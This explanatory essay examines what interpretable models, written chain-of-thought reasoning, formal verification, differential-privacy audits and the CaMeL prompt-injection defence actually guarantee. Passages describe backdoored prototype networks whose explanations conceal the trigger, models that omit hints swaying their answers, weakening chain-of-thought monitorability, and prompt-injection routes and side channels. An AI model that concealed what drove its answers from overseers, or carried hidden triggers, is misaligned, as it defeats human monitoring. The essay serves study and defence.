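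All of this can be true and the explanation can still be wrong, because the network measures similarity between lists of numbers and people judge it by eye. Suppose a patch of a bird's wing has the latent representation (2.0, 1.0) and a patch of a car's mirror has (2.1, 0.9). The squared distance between them is only 0.02, so the network treats them as almost identical, however different they look. The specification premise fails here because people want the answer to depend on similarity they can see, while the design only guarantees that it depends on the network's measure of similarity to the prototypes.

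*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this gap in ProtoPNet with two experiments. Specially designed noise and faint JPEG compression artifacts both distorted the model's similarity judgements.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes in ProtoViT, a recent prototype network for identifying birds, with patches from photographs of cars. Random substitution worked poorly, so they chose the car patches whose latent representations were closest to the original prototypes. The network then identified birds with 85% accuracy, while its explanations said that parts of the birds looked like parts of cars. The mismatch is obvious with cars, but it would be much harder to notice with prototypes from other birds, because people tend to find a resemblance when they expect one.

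Baniecki and Biecek also hid backdoors in prototype networks. An attacker creates a backdoor by training a model to change its answer when the input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. They attacked a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with 85% accuracy. After a simple backdoor attack, one of the prototypes highlighted the trigger, so a doctor who checked the explanation could have spotted it. They then trained the network to give its original explanation even when the trigger changed the diagnosis. In another version, the explanation also changed, but it drew attention away from the trigger. Such attacks require influence over the training, as did manipulating attention weights to hide a model's use of gender.

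The network in the skin experiment was PIP-Net. Its designers had already tried to narrow the gap between the two kinds of similarity by training it to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same picture. That may well improve the explanations when nobody is trying to mislead, but it did not stop someone from training the network to give misleading ones. *This Looks Like That, Because ...* suggests instead adding explanations of the prototypes after training. This may help users, but it brings back the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Rudin wanted to avoid.

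Baniecki and Biecek discuss concept bottleneck models as a defence against their attacks. These models have no stored image patches to swap, and a tester can compare their concept predictions with known labels. But leakage could allow a different attack, in which a trigger moves "has wings" from 0.97 to 0.91 and changes the model's answer while the concept prediction remains correct.

### Models that choose their own evidence

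In a select-then-predict model for text, a selector reads the whole text and picks out a few words, and a predictor gives the answer from those words alone. The displayed words seem certain to be a faithful explanation of the answer, because the predictor can't use words it never receives.

This design can fail because the selector sees the whole input. Suppose the selector works out whether a film review is positive or negative, then selects the word "the" for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. If the selector and predictor train together, the predictor can learn this code. The answer would then depend only on the displayed text, as intended, but the text would not explain the answer, because the real decision would have been made in the selector, which nobody can read.

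A selector can pick five words out of 100 in about 75 million ways, and such a code needs only two of them, one for positive and one for negative. In 2021 Jethani and colleagues showed that training a selector and a predictor together allows the selection to encode the answer. They proposed judging selections with a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. Because that predictor isn't trained with the selector, the two can't develop a shared code, and "the" alone would give the predictor almost no information about a review.

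This repair can show that the chosen words are real evidence for the answer, but not that the selector chose them for that reason or passed along the evidence against it. A selector biased against one director could pick the harshest sentence from every review of that director's films, and each sentence would still be a good reason for a negative answer.

### Language models with readable parts

Language models are harder to make interpretable, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage this with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). An activation function determines what each neuron passes on. In SoLU, a neuron with value xᵢ passes on

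xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where the sum covers every neuron in the layer. If one of four neurons has the value 4 and the others have 0, it passes on about 3.8. If all four have the value 2, each passes on only 0.5. A signal concentrated in one neuron gets through almost intact, whereas one spread over four loses three-quarters of its strength, so the network has a reason to give each feature its own neuron.

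In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear meaning from 35% to 60%. It also made the models perform worse until the researchers added a step that rescales the layer's output. They found signs that this step let the models use features spread across many neurons again, as small values that the rescaling amplified. They concluded that SoLU may make some features more readable by hiding others more deeply. The 60% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the readable neurons account for.

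A more recent attempt was better tested. In 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then isolated the part of a model that performs a simple task, such as ending a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. This part could still do the task with the rest of the model switched off, and the model failed when they removed only this part. Both results are direct evidence that the model uses the mechanism it displays, which a count of readable neurons can't provide. However, the tasks were simple and chosen by hand, and the researchers could not yet keep models readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the leading language models have.

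### Do transparent models help people catch mistakes?

Rudin expects errors and bias to be easier to find in a model that uses exactly what it displays. This is a claim about people, so testing it requires experiments with people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published a series of such experiments in 2021, with about 3,800 participants in all. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some could see how the model weighed those facts, while for others it was a black box.

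The models were simple weighted sums, so the display was accurate by construction. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow that output more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its weights were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who could not. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded those who saw the weights.

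Neither leakage nor an unfaithful display can explain this result. The inference and implementation premises held, but the specification premise failed because people wanted to be able to catch the model's mistakes, and seeing its arithmetic didn't make them able to. However, the participants were not professional valuers and had little at stake. A doctor or an auditor with training and more time might make better use of a transparent model, but finding out would require testing them with one that makes mistakes.

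## Does written reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

Nobody can yet read the internal computation of a leading language model, but most of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

The structure of language models gives a reason to take their written reasoning seriously. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information up through a fixed number of layers, and it can only get a result from the top back to the bottom by writing it down and then reading it. If a network has 100 layers and each step of reasoning takes at least one layer, it can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes anything. If it writes 50 tokens along the way, it can do about 5,000. To solve long problems, the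 model therefore has to write intermediate results in the text, so the text shows the reasoning.

The strong form of this argument is that the text is a complete and true account of how the model reached its answer. The weak form is only that, on tasks too hard to do without writing, the text must include some of the steps that produce the answer. The limit on layers supports only the weak form. The strong form does not follow from it, because a model can leave out anything it can work out within its layers, such as the fact that it copied an answer from the prompt.

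Many researchers have relied on something close to the strong form anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### Hints that models don't mention

To test the strong form, researchers usually add something to a question that pushes the model towards a particular answer. If the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tried this with prompts that attributed an answer to an expert or included worked examples whose answers followed a pattern. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features swayed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. Even a reply to this line of research, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, accepts that the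 test rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

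Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights. The rate at which models acknowledged influential hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so even the best model left out about one in ten. The rate depended more on a model's family and training method than on its size. The exact rates are uncertain because three automatic methods for judging whether a text acknowledges a hint gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

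How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The same model can therefore get very different results on tests that use different hints.

People who see only the final answer learn much less about how a model reached it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

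### Does the answer depend on the text?

Counting mentions doesn't show whether the model used the rest of the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by altering the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. In other runs, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

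The last two columns of the table show how much this tampering changed the answer. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean the model relied more on its written reasoning.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting the text | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
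| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the algebra problems, the written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science tasks it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning explained an answer the model would have given anyway. This is roughly what the weak form predicts, since the model relied most on its reasoning in the tasks where it did worst without reasoning. However, the model didn't always benefit much from relying on it. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy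 by only one point.

Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Larger models also relied less on the text for addition problems, where reliance grew as the sums got harder. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later re-examination, points to a problem with this measure. A model that can solve a problem without the text will give the same answer even if the text is changed, so low reliance may reflect skill rather than a misleading explanation. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and compare it with the text.

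Two further experiments tested other ways the text could help without showing the reasoning. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy compared with no text, so the extra computing time was not enough by itself. Paraphrasing the text barely changed accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the wording.

One design forces the answer to depend on the text. The model translates the question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program certainly produced the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that program instead of another. Models that select their own evidence have the same gap. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

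### Incomplete or idle?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an unmentioned hint does not always prove that the text is unfaithful. A short text compresses an enormous computation, so it always leaves things out. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours answer B. The model writes three arguments for B that it would not otherwise have produced, and picks B because of them. The text never mentions the professor, but the professor's opinion affected the answer through those arguments.

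They measured this by mixing prompts and texts. Let x be the original question and c the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let x′ and c′ be the versions with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when neither the prompt nor the written reasoning comes from the hinted run, 30% when only the prompt contains the hint, and 40% when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The hint's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect through the reasoning is 30. If the written reasoning didn't affect the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

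For the professor's hint, the reasoning text's effect on the answer differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not mention the hint. Reasoning text can also make the hinted answer less likely, as it did for a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, when the hint was in a question's metadata.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models try each question many times. One small model, Gemma, mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. They interpret this as evidence that a single written explanation is incomplete rather than false. But a 13% chance of mentioning the professor on each attempt would be enough to produce that figure, and a user normally sees only one attempt. When the answer was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts hardly made the small models more likely to mention the hint.

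Their automatic judge was also poor at spotting mentions. Only 36% of the texts it picked out mentioned the hint, and it missed 69% of all the texts that did. They repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

When written reasoning omits a hint that influenced the answer, the omission doesn't show whether the reasoning also affected the answer, but it is evidence that the reasoning is incomplete. That is enough to refute the strong claim that written reasoning fully shows how a model reached its answer. For example, if a professor's opinion swayed the model toward B but the text gives only three seemingly independent arguments for B, a reader can't tell from the text that the opinion mattered.

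### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The best-known defence of the weak form is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They claim that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this text by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is an observation about current models, which learned to write from human text, and they warn that further training could change this.

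They distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that merely tends to. The tendency is useful but could disappear. They concede that even when a model needs to write, the text might leave out the relevant reasoning. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the weak form directly. METR, which evaluates AI models, thought the earlier hints were too easy, because a model doesn't need to write about an answer it can read at a glance. It gave three models maths problems that they consistently failed, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems weren't multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others required the model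 to do a calculation or solve a puzzle.

In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor said that it was using one. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model that showed the calculation would pass even if it claimed to have seen it in a dream. When METR required the models to admit using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also wrote an unnatural prompt to make the models use clues they often ignored, and it acknowledges that this could have made them mention the clues more often than usual.

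For many purposes, it may be enough that a reader can tell what happened. METR gave a second model the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. Even with that accuracy, most flagged runs would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare.

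Evidence from inside models also supports the weak form. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) looked for signs of the final answer in models' internal states during reasoning. On tasks that combine several steps, a clear signal appeared only near the end of the reasoning. Earlier signals gave at most a rough idea of the answer, so the models had not simply worked it out first and justified it afterwards.

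### How much can newer models do without writing?

The weak form applies only to tasks that a model can't do without written reasoning, and the range of such tasks shrank sharply in 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts the length of task that Astra can complete this way with 50% success at roughly 15 to 40 minutes of human work, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

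That estimate is shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so they were too easy to show its limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail all of them. Without the imaginary tasks, the main estimate is two and a half hours. Leaving out the sets Astra mastered gives about nine minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well succeed on real tasks of the imaginary lengths.

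Human working time is also a poor guide to how many steps a model can do in a row. An informal test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without ...*, used questions that people who know the facts could answer in under two minutes. To answer one of them, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. In longer versions, the model first had to work out the city.

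| What the question names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, on which Belgrade lies | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The test ran each question only 20 or 50 times per model, but the pattern is what the weak form predicts. Astra still got worse as the chain grew longer, so it had a limit, though a higher one than its predecessor's.

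The architecture may be part of the reason. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers more than once before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, counting each layer once understates how many steps the model can do before it writes a token.

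Meaningless text can now also improve a model's answers. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points, whereas dots had not helped the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. The numbers can't store intermediate results, because they are fixed before the model starts. They presumably help by letting the model do more calculations in parallel, which the limit on consecutive steps doesn't rule out.

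OpenAI also measured how informative Astra's written reasoning is when it writes any. A second model read the reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it or which steps it had used to solve a maths problem. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more. Health questions that included a patient's opinion were an exception, because the opinion shifted Astra's answers while even its longer reasoning gave other grounds for them. Still, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did.

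Other models show some of the same change. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than past models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

Developers may be able to reverse part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative reasoning succeeded in several settings and also improved faithfulness. The paper treats missing information as a more basic problem than unreadable text or a careless reader, because no reader can recover what the model never wrote. It does not establish whether the gains last through further training.

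Anyone relying on the weak form therefore has to check, for each new model and each kind of task, that the model fails the task when it can't write out its reasoning. That check doesn't replace tests of faithfulness. Davies and Bearman argue that developers need separate tests for reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen, text that helps the model without describing what it computes, and information hidden in the wording. They found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

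## How well do proofs about software hold up?

An ordinary computer program is easier to reason about than a language model, because every instruction in it has an exact meaning. In formal verification, people use these exact meanings to prove that a program meets a written specification, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all possible inputs, not just the ones someone tested.

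Suppose someone proves that a sorting program always produces a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy that specification, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Even then, the proof covers only the source code. A compiler still has to translate that code into processor instructions, and the translated program depends on libraries and an operating system that may have no proofs.

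*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) lists what people must trust when they rely on a proof: the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them.

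### Random tests of a verified compiler

The best evidence that verification works comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If a program has only one correct output and two compilers produce different ones, at least one compiler is wrong. The hard part is generating such programs, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined. If a program relies on any of them, two compilers can disagree without either being wrong.

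Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently turned others into wrong machine code. With the commercial compilers, it took only a few hours to find both kinds of failure. (The counts don't rank the compilers, because most of the testing effort went into GCC and LLVM.)

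The testing tool Csmith found six bugs that made the CompCert compiler silently produce wrong code. CompCert's developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning, but all six bugs were in its front end, which had no proofs. In one of them, CompCert got the comparison −1 ≤ 1 wrong because it treated both numbers as unsigned, so −1 became a large positive number.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on an instruction field. The compiler could therefore try to store −44,432 in a field whose minimum is −32,768. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to catch such values, and it did.

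Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle end, the part of a compiler that rearranges code to make it faster. They had built Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs, and it had found them in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to some of that code. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, even with about six years of processor time spent looking. Csmith's programs leave out some common features of C, such as floating-point numbers and strings, so it could not have found every mistake.

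### Bugs at the edges of verified systems

Distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several computers so that a service survives if one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Eleven affected the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

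Most of the shim-layer bugs came from false assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old. Verdi erased its saved state before it had safely written the replacement, so a crash in between lost data.

One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory while listing what the server had missed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

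To test IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops a server from carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require this protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that applications could handle duplicates themselves. Breaking a program on purpose and rerunning the proof is an easy way to find such omissions, whether or not they are mistakes.

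None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found many protocol bugs among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary scripts where the bugs occurred were typically only a few hundred lines long, so testing them thoroughly is practical. The researchers' own testing tool detects 13 of the 16.

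### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026, two companies argued publicly about how much verification had achieved in Cryspen's cryptographic library, libcrux. The library includes ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a method of signing messages, both meant to withstand future quantum computers. The critic was Nadim Kobeissi, whose company is Symbolic Software. Its paper *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim that libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance".

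Both sides have a commercial interest. Cryspen's business is high-assurance software. Symbolic Software sells security services. In May 2026 it released *hpke-ng* (2026), which competes with hpke-rs, one of the Cryspen libraries it had criticised.

Filippo Valsorda reported the first bug in November 2025. Given the same starting value, libcrux produced different keys and signatures on different machines. The cause was an unverified substitute for an instruction that some processors lack. Cryspen fixed the bug, but someone outside the company filed the security advisory, which appeared in December.

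On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published several more bugs, all in unverified code. For example, hpke-rs numbered messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which would let an attacker forge or read some of them. The library also accepted certain malicious keys that make the shared secret predictable. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them four days later.

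Cryspen replied on 12 February. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, its co-founder Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He acknowledged two of the bugs in unverified code, one of which he had introduced himself, and stressed that such code needs ordinary testing and review. He also described the record of HACL*, an older verified library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. Its tools turn 245,000 lines of verified source into 135,000 lines of C and assembly, and the library also contains 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code for a particular type of machine. He gave no total number of bugs, but said that large verified components had remained free of them.

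The same day, Cryspen published an advisory, which GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, reproduces. It credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs.

Kobeissi's company also answered that day, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. It had found two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and a false statement in a proof. The simplest of the three concerns how ML-KEM expands a number x that it has compressed to d bits. The standard requires

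⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead had

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

The number 1,664 is correct in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. With d = 1, the wrong formula expands 0 to 832 instead of 0.

Libcrux itself used the right formula, so any attempt to prove that it matched this specification should have failed. But Symbolic Software found that Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although the documentation listed the code as verified. The build system also accepted, unchecked, the false statement that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. An unchecked false statement is dangerous in a proof because a contradiction can be used to prove anything.

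Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled full checking of the slowest proofs. Both accounts can be true only if "verification" includes runs that skip some proofs.

On 17 February, Symbolic Software (2026) reported two places where the running ML-DSA code broke the official standard, and two days later it reported another error in a specification. Cryspen fixed the running code in March. Bhargavan told The Register that month that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post that sides with Kobeissi.

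*The Verification Facade*, by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, then examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of its proofs. It presents five example programs whose proofs missed something important about security. In one, the code sets a bit to 1, the programmer tells the verifier to assume that it is 0, and the verifier passes the program despite the contradiction. These programs show what hax can miss, but they are not bugs in libcrux. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax verifies what it claims to for simple code with a fixed number of repetitions.

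The latest version of Kobeissi's paper, from June 2026, lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. At least three of those four are arguably not vulnerabilities, because the running code was correct. In that sense, Bhargavan's claim about verified code held. But customers who see the word "verified" will assume that somebody has run the proof, and for parts of libcrux nobody had. The implementation premise failed there, separately from the errors in the specifications.

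The table compares where the bugs were in the three investigations. CompCert's crashes are not included.

| Software | Unverified or connecting code | Specification or model | Proofs and tools | Verified code that broke its specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are impressive, but the zero for libcrux is the weakest evidence, because a proof that nobody runs can't reveal that a program breaks its specification. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with a verified library from Amazon and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had verified and in whether they ran their proofs automatically.

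### Errors that proofs caught before release

A list of bugs in released software leaves out those that verification caught before release. In May 2026, Apple published its own verified versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms also implemented in libcrux, and described what the work had uncovered. The code is part of a library on more than 2.5 billion devices.

Apple's engineers translated the official standards by hand into the language of a proof assistant, then proved that their C code computes the same results. This took more than 50,000 proof steps. They also wrote faster versions of some routines in assembly language and proved each one equivalent to the C routine it replaces.

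The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases, a number could go outside its expected range and produce a wrong result. Apple says its existing tests would have missed the error. Random testing is unlikely to hit a case this rare, but a proof has to cover it. The engineers also found and fixed an error in someone else's proof. This is Apple's account of its own work, but it has published the code and proofs, so outsiders can check them.

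Apple also says that the proofs assume the compiler works correctly, which the Csmith results give some reason to doubt. One tool could not handle every message length in ML-DSA, so the engineers relied on ordinary tests for part of that code. The proofs cover only whether the code produces correct results, so the team used other methods to check whether it leaks secret information, for example through how long a calculation takes.

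### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Some theorems guarantee a number instead of a yes-or-no property. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation, such as a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that uses random numbers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

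P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.21, adding or removing a person's record can make a result at most 1.23 times as likely, apart from δ. The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is to limit how much each record can affect an update to the weights, then add random noise. A proof gives the value of ε for that limit and amount of noise.

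An audit tests the claimed ε by trying to detect a record. The auditor trains many models with the record and many without it, then guesses from each model whether it had the record. If t is the share of models with the record that the auditor correctly identifies, and f is the share of the other models that the auditor wrongly says had it, the definition requires t ≤ e^ε × f + δ. Rearranging gives

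ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

The audit therefore produces a lower limit on the true ε, while the proof is supposed to give an upper limit. If the lower limit is above the claimed ε, the claim is false.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues audited the public code for a new training method whose inventors claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models with a chosen image and 100,000 without it. Their test detected the image in 4.922% of the models trained with it and wrongly reported it in 0.174% of the others. If the claim were true, a test with that false-positive rate could have detected the image in at most about 0.22% of the models trained with it.

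The two rates give an estimated lower limit of 3.34 for ε. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded with 99.99999999% confidence that ε was at least 2.79. One person's record could therefore make some results 16 times as likely, rather than the claimed maximum of 1.23 times. They traced the fault to the code, which added too little noise. The premise that the code correctly implemented the method was false, but the theory of differential privacy was not at fault.

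A low audit result would not have confirmed the claim, because a better test might detect the record more often. Even a correct ε may give less protection than people expect, because it applies to one record at a time. If someone has 20 records in the data and ε is 0.21 for each, the combined factor can reach e^4.2, or about 67, before counting δ.

### Rules enforced outside a language model

Nobody can verify a leading language model line by line, but designers can put ordinary software around it. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a design that protects an AI agent from prompt injection even if a language model inside it follows the attacker's instructions. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

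Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. CaMeL handles this in three stages:

1. A privileged model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program to get the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send anything itself.
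3. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the values against security rules.

An attacker who controls the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email. The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", which introduced CaMeL, pointed out this flaw in Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. CaMeL marks the address as untrusted because it came from the email, and the interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is on a list of trusted contacts or the user approves it.

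AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such designs, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops "nearly all" AgentDojo attacks, a slightly weaker claim because it also counts attacks that the guarantee doesn't cover.

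The guarantee leaves out several ways in which an attacker can do harm:

- Misleading text. An instruction hidden in a document can make the agent give the user a false summary. CaMeL controls actions, and its designers explicitly exclude this kind of attack.
- Side channels. Suppose a program fetches a web page once for every unread message. The owner of the page can count the visits and learn how many messages there are, although the program never sends the number. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system.
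- Bad rules. Somebody has to write the security rules and keep them up to date. If the rules often require approval, users may get into the habit of clicking "yes".
- Mislabelled text. CaMeL trusts what the user types, including anything the user has pasted from an untrusted page.

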